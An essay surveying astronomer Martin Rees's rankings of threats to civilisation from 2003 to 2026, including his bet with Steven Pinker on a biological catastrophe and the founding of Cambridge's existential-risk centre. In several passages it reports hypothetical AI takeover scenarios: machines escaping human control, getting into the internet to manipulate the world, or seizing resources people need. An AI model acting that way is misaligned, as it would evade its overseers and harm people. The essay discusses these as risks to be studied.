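# Martin Rees on AI among the Risks to Civilisation, 2003 to 2026

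## "Our Final Century" (2003): the 50 per cent estimate and the place of AI in it

Martin Rees is a British cosmologist who made his name studying black holes, quasars and the formation of galaxies. Born in 1942, he read mathematics at Cambridge, moved into astrophysics in the late 1960s, and held the honorary title of Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025. He was also president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, from 2005 to 2010. Outside astronomy, he is known for publicly ranking the threats to civilisation, a reputation that dates from a short book he published in the spring of 2003.

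Heinemann published Rees's book in Britain as *Our Final Century*, removing the question mark he had wanted at the end of the title. The American publisher, Basic Books, changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of a long list of threats in the book. Most readers remembered the 50 per cent estimate, but many of them misremembered what it referred to.

The confusion is between two very different sizes of disaster. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A severe setback is damage to civilisation on the scale of a catastrophic nuclear war, which most of humanity might survive. In *Science in a Complex World*, a lecture he gave in London in June 2004, Rees estimated that all-out nuclear war during the Cold War would have killed a billion people. Billions more would have survived to rebuild.

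One risk can rank above another because it is more likely, more severe, or could happen sooner, and these three rankings can differ widely. For example, a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth would be as severe as any risk could be, but Rees thought it about as unlikely as anything he discussed.

### What the 50 per cent covers

Rees thought the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty that our present civilization on Earth will survive" until 2100, a sentence the physicist Robert Park quotes in *End of the world?*, his review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology. Interviewers pressed Rees on what he meant by "survive". When Vision's interviewer asked in *Our Fragile Future* whether he was predicting the end of the world, he said he meant a setback "as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war" and thought it unlikely that everyone would die. He told Newsweek in June 2003, "We won't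 be wiped out, but there's a severe risk to civilization." ARTelevision (2003) copied that interview onto a discussion forum in *Welcome to the World's Final Century!*. A decade later, Rees gave the same account of what he had believed in the New Statesman (2014).

Several accounts nevertheless treated Rees's estimate about civilisation as one about human extinction. *Sir Martin Rees* (Walker, 2003), a BBC profile, opened by giving the human race a 50/50 chance, although it correctly quoted his sentence about civilisation a few paragraphs later. *Worst possible scenarios* (King, 2003) gave humankind the same odds. The publisher's blurb, reproduced in GMWatch's *Leading scientist warns GE could wipe out life on earth* (2003), applied them to "our species". In January 2019 The Economist wrote that Rees had put the risk of human extinction at around 50 per cent, and *The Economist* (CSER, 2019),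 a news item from the Cambridge research centre he co-founded, repeated the line. The philosopher A. C. Grayling came closer to Rees's meaning in *Apocalypse Now*. He also gave roughly even odds of humankind's survival, but added the proviso "at least without one or more major catastrophes".

Rees is partly to blame for this misreading. Straight after the fifty-fifty sentence, he raised the possibility that technology might foreclose life's "human and posthuman future", posthuman meaning descended from or made by humans but no longer human. That is an existential risk in the full sense, and he gave no probability for it in that passage, so a hurried reader could easily apply the 50 per cent to it. The British subtitle, a question about whether the human race would survive the century, probably added to the confusion.

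### A judgement with no model behind it

Rees did not calculate the odds, although Scientific American's profile, *Doom and Gloom by 2100* (Wakefield, 2004), reported that he "calculates" them. When a later interviewer, in Vision's *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, asked him what the figure rested on, he answered that "we can't really calculate it" and again put the risk at 50 per cent or more. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, had already called the number eye-catching but "pretty much guesswork", because most of the dangers combine a tiny chance with an enormous loss. The diplomat and environmentalist Crispin Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003), wondered whether the figure was right at all, but his doubt was also a hunch, based on greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense.

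Rees's own remarks show how loose the figure was. He told Newsweek that he would make the same sort of assessment if he considered only the nuclear threat. But if nuclear weapons alone bring the risk to 50 per cent, the other threats in the book must push it higher. If those threats together carried an independent risk of 20 per cent, for example, the total would be 60 per cent. Rees gave the same round number for one threat as for all of them, as people do when they are giving a general impression of the danger. About ten years later, io9 asked whether he had changed the odds, and he said, "It's about the same."

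Can the years since 2003 tell us whether he was right? Hardly, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the risk is the same every year. For a 50 per cent chance of getting through the 97 years from 2003 to 2100, the yearly risk p has to satisfy

(1 − p)^97 = 0.5

which makes p about 0.007, or 0.7 per cent a year. The chance of getting through the first 23 years, to 2026, is then 0.993^23, or about 85 per cent. So even if Rees was exactly right, the likeliest outcome by far was that nothing on this scale would have happened by now, and nothing has.

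By the same calculation, a forecaster who put the century's risk at only 10 per cent would have expected 23 years without a severe setback with a probability of roughly 98 per cent. Someone who started out evenly split between the two forecasts would, after those 23 years, favour the lower one only slightly, by about 53 to 47.

Assuming a constant risk also makes the test look stronger than it would under Rees's own view, because he expected the danger to grow as technology spread. If the yearly risk rises linearly from zero in 2003 and the total risk reaches 50 per cent by 2100, the chance of reaching 2026 without a setback is about 96 per cent.

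### The threats on the list

Rees treated nuclear war as the familiar risk. The Cold War had ended without one, but he thought this was partly luck, and he saw the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as the narrowest escape. He compared the outcome to surviving Russian roulette, which doesn't show that playing was sensible. Nobody can uninvent the weapons, and over fifty or a hundred years new superpowers could face each other in a standoff and handle it worse than Kennedy and Khrushchev did. In the meantime, more countries might acquire a bomb, or terrorists might get hold of nuclear material.

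Rees worried that a biological attack would require few resources. He told La Stampa (2005) that building a nuclear weapon takes a state's money and facilities, whereas a small group or even one person can afford the equipment for a biological one. King's review cites the book's example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members searched for the Ebola virus in Africa in the 1990s without finding it; a decade later, they might have tried to assemble it in a home laboratory from stretches of DNA bought over the internet. Rees worried equally about bioterror, the deliberate release of a dangerous pathogen, and what he called bioerror, an accident with the same effect. In 2002 he bet $1,000 that one or the other would cause a million deaths by 2020.

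Rees discussed nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, through the "grey goo" scenario, in which tiny machines copy themselves, escape, and consume all living matter. He granted that the odds were remote, but included the scenario for the same reason as the physics experiments, which he grouped under the heading of a "Pascalian wager", after Pascal's argument that a large enough stake can justify attention to a small chance. The seriousness of a risk is its probability multiplied by its consequences. His main physics case was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States, built to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. Some physicists had asked whether such a machine might set off the destruction of the Earth. In the South China Morning Post's *Doomsday prophet places a bet against the odds*, Rees put the odds of mishaps of that kind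 at a billion to one against, or lower. With about six billion people then alive, a one-in-a-billion chance gives an expected toll of about six deaths, excluding the generations that would never be born, and most of the argument is about whether to count them.

Park put the threat from grey goo at zero. He pointed out that bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and that they stop when the local food runs out.

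The remaining threats are environmental. Rees set aside asteroids, earthquakes and eruptions as natural threats "no greater for us than they were for the Romans or the Neanderthals", but human activity is making global warming and the loss of species worse. He again argued for precaution, and did not accept uncertainty in the climate forecasts as a reason for delay. Tickell agreed that these problems were getting worse but did not think they endangered civilisation.

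### Millions of fingers on the button

Rees's argument linking the newer threats concerns the harm that individuals could do. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), an article published the month before the book came out in Britain, he imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine". One person's irrational act or mistake would be enough to set it off. He doubted that the world could ever reach that extreme, any more than a very high house of cards can stand. But long before that point, technology would give millions of people the power to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks. An attack wouldn't require an organised network, only someone with the mindset of a computer-virus writer. News coverage would amplify each incident, everyone would know that it could happen again, and society might corrode under the strain.

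If a million people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using them in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 63 per cent. Making people saner on average does little about the few who remain dangerous.

In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had proposed giving up the hazardous lines of science and keeping the rest. Rees thought this could not work, because the same discovery usually has good and bad uses and nobody can foresee them. The inventors of the laser, for example, were not thinking of eye surgery. Even if governments did agree on a ban, he expected it to be as hard to enforce worldwide as the drug laws. In *Dark Material* (Rees, 2006), a lecture in memory of the anti-nuclear physicist Joseph Rotblat, he explained that when one country regulates alone, its most dynamic researchers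 and companies move to a more permissive one.

Reviewers found this persuasive but were left wondering what to do about it. Universe Today's *Book Review* complained that the book was short on solutions. Campbell (2003), in *Our Final Century*, thought the main suggestion was far more intrusive surveillance, which Rees seemed willing to consider. Park objected that caution has victims too. He wrote that if HIV had appeared ten years earlier, doctors could not have identified the infection until patients had full-blown AIDS, and the epidemic would have been far worse.

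### Where AI stood

The book mentions the possibility of an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and displace or dominate humanity. Walker's profile lists "even a take-over by super-intelligent machines", Turney mentions super-intelligent robots, and Park counts superintelligent computers among the book's primary concerns, alongside pathogens and nanomachines. But none of the chapter titles in *Our final hour* names computers, robots or AI, and Rees's one-page article of April 2003 about what worried him does not mention machine takeover.

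In the 2004 lecture, Rees described an argument that he attributed, a little mockingly, to "rather flaky futurologists" from California. They argued that once a computer is more intelligent than people, it can design a better computer, which designs a better one again, and from then on machines make the discoveries. Rees called this "probably science fiction", though he added that "we can't be absolutely sure". Later in the lecture he described Joy's fears, which included computers taking over, as remote, but said the threat from biotechnology "already looms large".

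Campbell's review is the best evidence of when Rees, in the book, expected these threats to arise. Campbell reports that Rees was more concerned about technology that already existed, or was likely to within twenty years, than about takeover by supercomputers or nanomachines, which belonged to a "more remote future". Rees found grim comfort in this order, because if the near-term fears came true, technology would never advance far enough for machines to take over.

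In 2003 Rees placed biological threats above AI in both likelihood and nearness. Turney found engineered viruses closer to reality than the book's other threats, and New York Press' *Smile!* took biotechnology to be, for Rees, "by far the most urgent and intractable" of current threats. The common claim that he also placed nanotechnology above AI looks wrong, or is at least unproven. Rees called runaway nanomachines remote, Campbell has them arriving in the same distant future as the supercomputers, and the 2004 lecture treats Joy's fears together as remote. Newspapers gave grey goo more coverage than AI, partly because Prince Charles had recently become alarmed by it, but that doesn't show how Rees ranked the two. Ranking the threats by severity changes the order, because either kind of runaway machine could in principle kill everyone, while Rees's biological bet concerned a million deaths.

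It is also uncertain whether Rees ranked biological threats first overall. The South China Morning Post's interviewer had the impression that the nuclear threat bothered him most, and when La Stampa asked what scared him most, he began with nuclear weapons. But according to King, the book predicts that newer threats from individuals and small groups will overshadow the nuclear one in coming years. Both accounts are probably right, since the interviews describe his worries at the time and King describes what the book expected later.

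Rees told Vision in this period that the fastest-moving technologies were miniaturisation and information technology, and that "those are both benign". He meant benign for the environment, because they let people live better without using more raw materials. He was not calling them safe, since in the 2004 lecture he warned that even these advances would have a dark side, and in the 2006 one he listed biotechnology as benign alongside information technology. The worries he voiced about computers in these years were usually about a person using one to attack everybody else.

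## The wager with Steven Pinker on a biological catastrophe

In 2002, the year before *Our Final Century* came out, Rees bet on his fear of bioterror and bioerror by posting a prediction on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's website for public wagers whose winnings go to charity. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), published in Wired magazine that May, listed it as one of three bets still without an opponent. Rees repeated the prediction in his book and told the South China Morning Post, "I hope I lose".

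Nobody accepted Rees's bet for fifteen years, until Steven Pinker did in 2017. Pinker is a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, best known outside his field for arguing that violence, poverty and disease have declined over the long run.

### The terms

Rees predicted in *Wired* that bioterror or bioerror would lead to a million casualties in a single event by 2020. The wording that Pinker accepted, which appears in the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020), also requires the casualties to fall within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. Casualties from an attack or accident in the last days of 2020 could therefore have counted until the middle of 2021.

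The composer and writer Bob Ostertag reproduced the bet's rule for counting casualties in *Better Long* (2020). The figure comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or a British public health body, whichever gives the highest. It should ideally include people who need hospital treatment, so a casualty need not die, and it excludes deaths that the pathogen causes only indirectly. Accounts from 2003 nevertheless describe a million deaths, and that version is still repeated. Wired's text shows that the Long Bets entry said "casualties" from the start, which makes the registered prediction easier to fulfil than the one the newspapers described.

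Accounts of the stake also differ. Rees offered $1,000 in 2002, then the site's minimum. By 2017 the minimum had dropped to $200 from each side, according to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. The Long Now Foundation lists the stakes of the Rees–Pinker bet as $400, almost certainly the combined total for both sides. The same list gives $2,000 for another wager that Wired put at $1,000, and Gwern gives $20,000 for one that Wired put at $10,000. Each man therefore probably risked $200, although their own later article and most of the press mention only the $400.

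### Rees's case and Pinker's

On Long Bets, Rees repeated the book's argument that biotechnology would empower too many people for any rules to contain. He had much more evidence to cite by the time he and Pinker wrote *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* for the New Statesman (Rees, 2021). In 2011 a Dutch group and an American one showed that it was surprisingly easy to make the H5N1 influenza virus both deadlier and better at spreading. Evolution usually favours one of these traits at the expense of the other, because a virus that kills its host can't use that host to spread. Defenders of such "gain-of-function" research say it helps them prepare vaccines before the same mutations arise naturally. The American government stopped funding it in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. A year later a team in Edmonton reported that it had built the extinct horsepox virus from scratch, which implied that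 somebody could build smallpox.

Scientists tried to police themselves in 1975, when leading molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on which recombinant DNA experiments nobody should do. But the field is now far more international and more commercial, and Rees doubted that any such agreement would hold everywhere.

His other argument was that a few rare and extreme pandemics account for most of the total risk, just as a sudden financial crash can wipe out many years of small gains. On this view, a long run of good years is poor evidence of safety, and the improving trends in Pinker's books, which Rees accepted as real, could make people overconfident.

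Pinker's entry on Long Bets began by arguing that people judge an event probable if they can easily imagine it, as they can the release of a superbug. He added that people treat pessimists as serious and responsible, and optimists as complacent, so there are more gloomy forecasts than the facts justify. He listed some that had failed, including nuclear war between the superpowers, the population bomb, and the Y2K bug that was supposed to cripple computers at the end of 1999. Gwern's survey of Long Bets gives him some support, since false predictions outnumbered true ones by more than three to one among those that had expired and were easy enough to judge.

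Two of Pinker's examples are weaker than they look. Programmers spent years repairing Y2K faults beforehand, and Rees attributed the absence of a nuclear war partly to luck. Pinker's point that pessimism is rewarded is a fair reason to discount experts' alarm, but it is little evidence of what a pathogen could do.

Pinker next argued from the base rate that an extreme and specific kind of event is unlikely if it has never happened. The only successful bioterror attacks he could find were the Rajneeshee cult's, which made 751 people ill and killed none, and the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five. An accidental leak of anthrax from a Soviet weapons programme had killed another 66. A million casualties would be more than 1,300 times the toll of the cult's attack. Pinker granted that wars and pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning that enormous events are unlikely but not astronomically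 so. This weakens his argument from the small size of past attacks, because in a thick-tailed distribution the largest event can be far larger than any before it.

His best argument, to my mind the one a reader should take most seriously, would multiply small fractions together.

Pinker argued that few people want to kill strangers at random, and that only some of those have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. He added that elaborate plots tend to fail because of incompetence, defection or surveillance. Rees replied that even one success would be too many if the damage spread worldwide.

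Pinker and Rees differ over the fraction of would-be mass killers who could make a suitable virus. Pinker's argument holds only if this fraction stays tiny, but Rees forecast that it would grow. Suppose, as an illustration, that 10,000 people want to kill indiscriminately. If one in 100,000 of them could make such a virus, the expected number of dangerous people is 0.1. If better tools raise the fraction to one in a thousand, the expected number is ten.

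The argument also covers only the bioterror half of the bet. An accident requires no malice, and the same mishaps that ruin a terrorist's plan can let a virus out of a well-run laboratory. Pinker's list of precedents includes one leak, but his points about motive and conspiracy do not apply to bioerror, which is the subject of the dispute over Covid-19.

### Covid-19 and the deferred settlement

Covid-19 passed the threshold easily. The science writer Matt Ridley counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December, so the second half of the year would have been enough even if the bet had counted only deaths. But the wording excludes natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted the bet otherwise. Both men agreed early on that Rees would win if the virus came from a laboratory.

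The bet came due in the first week of January 2021. Most experts then thought that the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two conferred by email and agreed at once to wait, because they could not dismiss a leak of an altered coronavirus from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. By the time their joint article appeared that June, the laboratory theory had gained support and President Biden had ordered an intelligence report on it. Rees and Pinker still described an animal origin as the majority view among experts, and warned that the bet might never be settled.

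In 2022 they found a way to settle the bet. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of eleven listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explained in *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, that they had borrowed this test from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus because their own terms were too vague.

Ridley thought this would make Pinker the winner when Rees deserved to win. In *Wuhan wager*, published in The Spectator in December 2024, he argued that Covid was exactly what Rees had predicted. The year before the outbreak, the Wuhan scientists were party to a plan to insert a feature called a furin cleavage site into a sarbecovirus, a rare kind of bat virus. In 2019 a sarbecovirus with that feature appeared for the first and only time, in Wuhan. Ridley went through the eleven agencies, one of which, Public Health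 England, no longer existed, and concluded that none was likely to give a verdict either way.

He was right about the agencies. The Metaculus question that fits his description, written by a user called Tamay, resolved No on 2 January 2025, so Pinker won on the agreed test. Nothing public seems to show whether the Long Now Foundation has formally recorded a winner or paid the charity.

The choice of judge could change who won the bet. Rees would have won under a rule requiring any two American intelligence bodies to favour a laboratory origin, because the FBI and the US Department of Energy both leaned that way by 2023. Pinker would have won under a rule requiring most of them to do so, since a separate Metaculus question, opened in 2021, on whether most of those bodies would favour a leak by 2025 also resolved No.

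Neither man thought the result settled whether the virus came from a laboratory. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin, though he had also said, "I hope we never do find out what happened in Wuhan", because identifying a culprit would worsen relations between America and China. Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6, so although he was about to win the bet, he thought he had more likely lost it on its original terms.

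### The evidence on where the virus came from

The case for an animal origin rests largely on evidence from the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. Peter Miller, whose arguments Pinker credits with influencing him, defended that case in a debate in which each side staked $100,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, Miller pointed out that the first five officially confirmed patients were vendors at the market and that half of the next forty had links to it. Both judges decided in Miller's favour.

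However, if doctors looked hardest for the disease among people connected with the market, they would find many early cases there wherever the virus had started. Weissman (2026) disputes the inference from case locations and genetic samples and argues that several lines of evidence point to an earlier introduction somewhere else.

The evidence for a leak is circumstantial too. Ridley's coincidence of place and virus type is striking, but nobody has shown that the Wuhan laboratory carried out the planned experiment. Silver (2026), in *A New Piece of the Puzzle of Covid’s Origin*, describes a series of failures in the city's biohazard disposal system in the months before the pandemic. Those failures make an escape more plausible, but they do not show that the laboratory had the virus.

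Official bodies disagree about the origin of Covid-19. In January 2025 the CIA, which had not previously taken a side, judged a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, but with low confidence, a term intelligence agencies use when their information is thin or hard to corroborate. In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group of 27 experts on the origins of new pathogens found that the weight of the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not supplied the information needed to investigate one. Both judgements came after the wager's agreed deadline.

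In August, Turley (2026) reported in *This is Going to Surprise Some People* that Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden White House's response to Covid, now considers a leak from the Wuhan institute the most likely explanation. Jha is well informed, but his change of mind is not new evidence, and the origin of Covid remains unknown.

### How much one bet can show

In 2021 UnHerd treated the wager as a contest between two outlooks, and suggested that a laboratory origin for Covid-19 would be a reason to heed people like Rees over people like Pinker. The strength of that reason is hard to judge, because the bet doesn't show how confident either man was. Long Bets allows only even odds, so Pinker would have taken the same side whether he thought the chance of a catastrophe was 5 per cent or 45.

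Suppose, with invented figures, that Rees gave the event a probability of 60 per cent and Pinker 5 per cent. The evidence favours whichever man gave the higher probability to what actually happened, by the ratio of the two probabilities:

- if the event happened: 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 to 1 in favour of Rees
- if it did not: 0.95 / 0.40 ≈ 2.4 to 1 in favour of Pinker

An observer who began evenly split between Rees and Pinker would end up 92 per cent on Rees's side if the event happened and 70 per cent on Pinker's if it did not. The event would be stronger evidence than its absence because it would have astonished Pinker, while its absence would only have mildly surprised Rees.

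Nobody knows which case applies, but the observer can average over them. Pinker's own probability of 0.6 for a laboratory leak gives 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.30, or about 67 per cent for Rees. These figures favour Rees by about two to one, although he lost the bet.

That is probably too generous to Rees, because 60 per cent fits the full period from 2002 better than the four years left when Pinker accepted. If the risk was constant over the eighteen years and totalled 60 per cent, the risk in the last four was only about 18 per cent. If it climbed steadily from zero, the figure was about 30 per cent. On Rees's own assumed view, even odds were therefore a good offer for Pinker in 2017. At 18 per cent instead of 60, a laboratory leak would favour Rees by 3.6 to 1, and a natural origin would favour Pinker by less than 1.2 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

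The wager tests Rees's view of biological risk, not his view of AI. Pinker's complaints about vivid imagination and the rewards of pessimism could apply equally to forecasts of an AI takeover, but the origin of a coronavirus has no bearing on whether those complaints would be right about AI.

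## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Rees's writing on AI, 2012 to 2017

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create the internet phone service Skype. When Price asked what he was working on, Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds against AI. That day he thought an AI accident was as likely to kill him as cancer or heart disease.

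Price was about to become Bertrand Russell professor of philosophy at Cambridge, and he already knew Rees, who was then Master of Trinity College. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013), an essay for the New York Times, he recalled seeing a role for himself as "a kind of catalyst between these two activists". He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, and in November 2012 the university announced that the three of them planned a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

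Tallinn brought the alarm about AI. At an anniversary panel that CSER (2021) wrote up, he said that in 2011 the study of such risks had lacked money, talented researchers and reputation. Rees could help most with reputation. He had also been involved with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a student and with the Pugwash conferences on arms control in the 1980s, and he had often pressed Cambridge to take on large questions of policy. Tallinn remembered three different visions for the centre among its founders. The first, which sounds like Rees's, was to build strong links to the British government, and the others were to make the topic count for more in the world and to do deep academic research.

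Price did the academic organising. He had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, but he also saw no compelling grounds for confidence that humanity would come through in reasonable shape. He pointed out that people dominate other species because of what the human brain can do, even though it has to fit through a birth canal and run on very little energy. Machines have no such limits, so they might one day do the same things far better. They could threaten people without being hostile. An automated furniture factory might work out that it could produce more by taking over resources that people need to survive.

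When he introduced Rees in the essay, Price added in brackets that biotechnology "gets most attention, in his work".

### Killer robots in the newspapers

News coverage made the centre sound like an institute for studying robots. Hui (2012) began an Associated Press report, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, by asking whether computers could take over the world, and quoted Price but not Rees. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) added "believe it or not". Fox News called the subject "Terminator studies", after the films in which intelligent machines try to exterminate humanity, although it also listed climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology alongside AI. On the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* collected the headlines, including "Killer robots? Cambridge brains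 to assess AI risk", and complained that they invariably came with pictures of red-eyed robot heads.

The University of Cambridge's own announcement, like the press coverage, emphasised AI. It opened with I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician and wartime codebreaker, who wrote in 1965 that an ultra-intelligent machine would be humanity's "last invention", because such machines would produce better ones. Most of the rest was also about AI, and the quotations again came from Price, with none from Rees.

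Rees put things differently when he wrote or spoke for himself. His 2012 article for the Guardian ran under a headline about "Terminator studies", but he did not discuss science fiction in it and gave more room to other risks than to AI. Around the same time he listed the dangers for an American radio programme from WNYC Studios: nuclear war, bioterror, pandemics, cyberterrorism, climate change, "and perhaps computer networks will develop a mind of their own". He added that the last of these might or might not be science fiction. Asked for his lowest-probability existential risk, he picked the runaway computer and said he hoped its probability was zero, "but I don't know". He also suggested, as part of the launch publicity for the centre he had co-founded, that the risks journalists like best may be the least probable.

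In March 2013 Rees made the general case in a *Science* editorial, *Denial of Catastrophic Risks*. He began with how hard it is to persuade a public raised on Hollywood disasters that real ones could arrive as unexpectedly as the 2008 financial crisis. He thought people in rich countries fret about air crashes, carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation, but neglect events that have not happened yet and could devastate the world if they happened even once. He expected such disasters to come from the "misapplication" of technologies that already existed or might emerge within decades, though he allowed that some of the imagined scenarios might be science fiction. "Misapplication" implies that somebody applies the technology badly, as with a pathogen or a cyberattack, so it is an odd word for a machine pursuing its own goals.

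### Jobs, misuse and machines that go rogue

Over the next few years Rees gave essentially the same talk many times with updated examples, and the order in which he listed the risks hardly changed. In January 2014, in *The overlooked risks that threaten our world* (Rees, 2014), an interview for the World Economic Forum, he started with extreme climate change, cyberattacks and breakdowns in communications. Then, "more speculatively", he mentioned lethal viruses made in a home laboratory and an AI smarter than people.

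The fullest version is *The world in 2050 and beyond* (Rees, 2014), a lecture he gave at Harvard that November and published in the New Statesman. His "worst nightmare" was an environmental fanatic with biohacking skills who believes that the planet has a few billion people too many. He thought terrorists with definite political aims would hesitate to release a pathogen because nobody can control where it goes, but that such a fanatic would not care. He discussed AI later in the lecture, in a part about the world beyond 2050, where he said that the trends should make people even more anxious.

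AI appeared there in three roles. The first was economic. Robots would replace white-collar workers as well as factory hands, and would probably transform society before 2100 even if they remained "idiot savants", brilliant at narrow tasks and helpless at others. The second was as an instrument of power. Rees wrote, in a single sentence, that a future "hyper computer" might give its controller dominance over international finance and strategy. The third was AI takeover. A machine with a mind of its own might get into the internet and manipulate the rest of the world, with goals unrelated to human wishes, or might treat people as an encumbrance. Rees took no position on whether this would happen. He reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind already wanted guidelines for responsible work in the field, while the roboticist Rodney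 Brooks thought the fears were too far from reality to worry about.

Later in the lecture Rees said that the environmental and technological scenarios he had described could cause catastrophic setbacks but would not kill everyone, so they were not strictly "existential". He then asked whether anything could end all life, and gave particle accelerators as his example. He did the same in Oxford a year later. If he had thought AI was the main existential risk, he would probably have mentioned it at that point, even though ending all life is harder than ending humanity, which a machine that treats people as an encumbrance might well do.

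In May 2015 Rees came closest to naming a date. *How soon will robots take over the world?* (Rees, 2015), written for the Telegraph, opens with an anecdote about an Indian tycoon who mistook him for an astrologer and an admission that scientists are "rotten forecasters". A press report reposted on a blog, *We're witnessing a momentous speed-up in artificial intelligence* (2015), nevertheless announced that AI was leading humanity to its "ultimate destruction". In the passages the report quotes, Rees predicts that machines will far outthink people in the distant future, but does not say they will destroy anyone. According to the same report, he mentioned other people's estimates that the process would begin within 25 years, or by about 2040. His more immediate questions were whether driverless cars could tell one obstacle from another, and whether a military drone could be trusted to find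 a particular person and decide whether to fire.

That spring he also gave his clearest ranking of the period, saying in Scientific American's *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank* that "bioerror and bioterror rank highest on my personal risk register" for the next 10 to 20 years. On AI he said only that experts disagreed, with some expecting human-level machines before the middle of the century and others thinking the prospect very remote.

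### How soon

His own guesses about timing remained vague. In the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, from around 2013, he expected robots with superhuman intellect "within a few centuries", and said that robots should remain idiot savants, unable to outwit people. In *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, which Prospect magazine extracted from the Oxford lecture at the end of 2015, he said that human-level AI might take decades or centuries.

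He used much of the same text on 9 February 2017 for a lecture at the University of Bath, *The World in 2050 and Beyond*. In the Oxford version, his example of an impressive recent result was a DeepMind program that had worked out the rules of old Atari games and then played them better than people. In the Bath version, DeepMind had beaten the world champion at Go, which Rees called a remarkable feat, and another program could bluff as well as the best human poker players. He stressed that the designers could not say how these programs reached their decisions. Yet his estimate for human-level AI was again decades or centuries, a range so wide that few new results would have required him to change it.

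Rees also gave the same timescale for biotechnology in both lectures, "within 10 or 15 years", although they were more than a year apart. Taken literally, this moved the end of the range from 2030 to 2032, while his bet had put the catastrophe before the end of 2020. A forecast is hard to prove wrong if its date keeps moving later, and this applies to biotechnology, the risk he ranked first, as much as to AI.

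On the day of the Bath lecture, Times Higher Education published Rees's short article *Watching the doomsday clock together* (Rees, 2017). He wrote about network failure, pandemics, panic on social media, cyberattacks, and bioerror and bioterror. He then gave AI a few lines, as a longer-term concern of "some experts" for 2050 and beyond, and left out jobs.

When Vision interviewed Rees in June 2017, he put AI's effect on jobs first. He thought machines would take over routine accountancy, legal work, medical diagnosis and surgery sooner than plumbing or gardening. He wanted governments to tax the wealth that robots produce and spend it on many secure, well-paid jobs for carers. He saw whether AI would approach human intelligence as a longer-term question.

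In the same interview he restated his famous estimate as "at least a 50 percent risk" of a very severe setback to civilisation by 2100. He named two possible causes, neither of them an AI takeover: the pressure of nine or ten billion people on the planet or, more likely, small groups misusing powerful technologies by error or design.

Does "at least" mean that he had become gloomier since 2003? If the yearly risk is constant and adds up to 50 per cent over the 97 years from 2003, then after 14 quiet years the risk for the remaining 83 is

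1 − 0.5^(83/97) ≈ 0.45

so a forecaster who still said 50 would have raised the estimate a little. But Rees thought the danger was growing. If the yearly risk climbs steadily from zero in 2003, the risk still to come in 2017 is about 49 per cent, and repeating the old figure is just what consistency requires. Nothing in the restatement calls for a new fear of AI to explain it, and the number was never precise enough to show one.

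### A change of mind, or a loan of reputation

Rees may have changed his mind about AI during these years. In 2004 he had credited the idea of machines designing better machines to flaky Californian futurologists, and called it probably science fiction. Ten years later he credited it to Good, and named Russell and Hassabis among those who wanted precautions. In 2015 he described *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI takeover, as "scary and scholarly", and wrote that he thought it likely that machines would "gain dominance on Earth". That prediction goes well beyond anything he had said in 2004, but it comes from a passage about the next billion years and is missing from the Bath version.

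The other reading is that Rees lent his standing to a concern that was mainly Tallinn's and Price's. A set of interviews for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, from about 2017, gives good evidence for this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's executive director, said Rees was the adviser particularly worried about biological weapons, while Price, Tallinn and Russell feared losing control of AI. When the interviewer asked Rees to rank bio, cyber, AI, climate and the environment, he put the misuse of biotechnology and cyberattacks first in the short term, and damage to nature and the climate first in the long term, but left out AI. Earlier in the conversation he had said that no one would call a computer takeover impossible, but that he leaned towards thinking it "rather remote". Tallinn told the 2021 panel that the missing reputation had greatly improved, and CSER gave part of the credit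 to having "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in the same name.

Rees was more active than "lent" suggests. He had included superintelligent machines in his book eight years before Price's taxi ride. He also wanted an institution that would study engineered pandemics and failing networks, and the centre gave him one. He did not behave much like a patron, since he told radio listeners that the most famous item on the centre's agenda might have zero probability.

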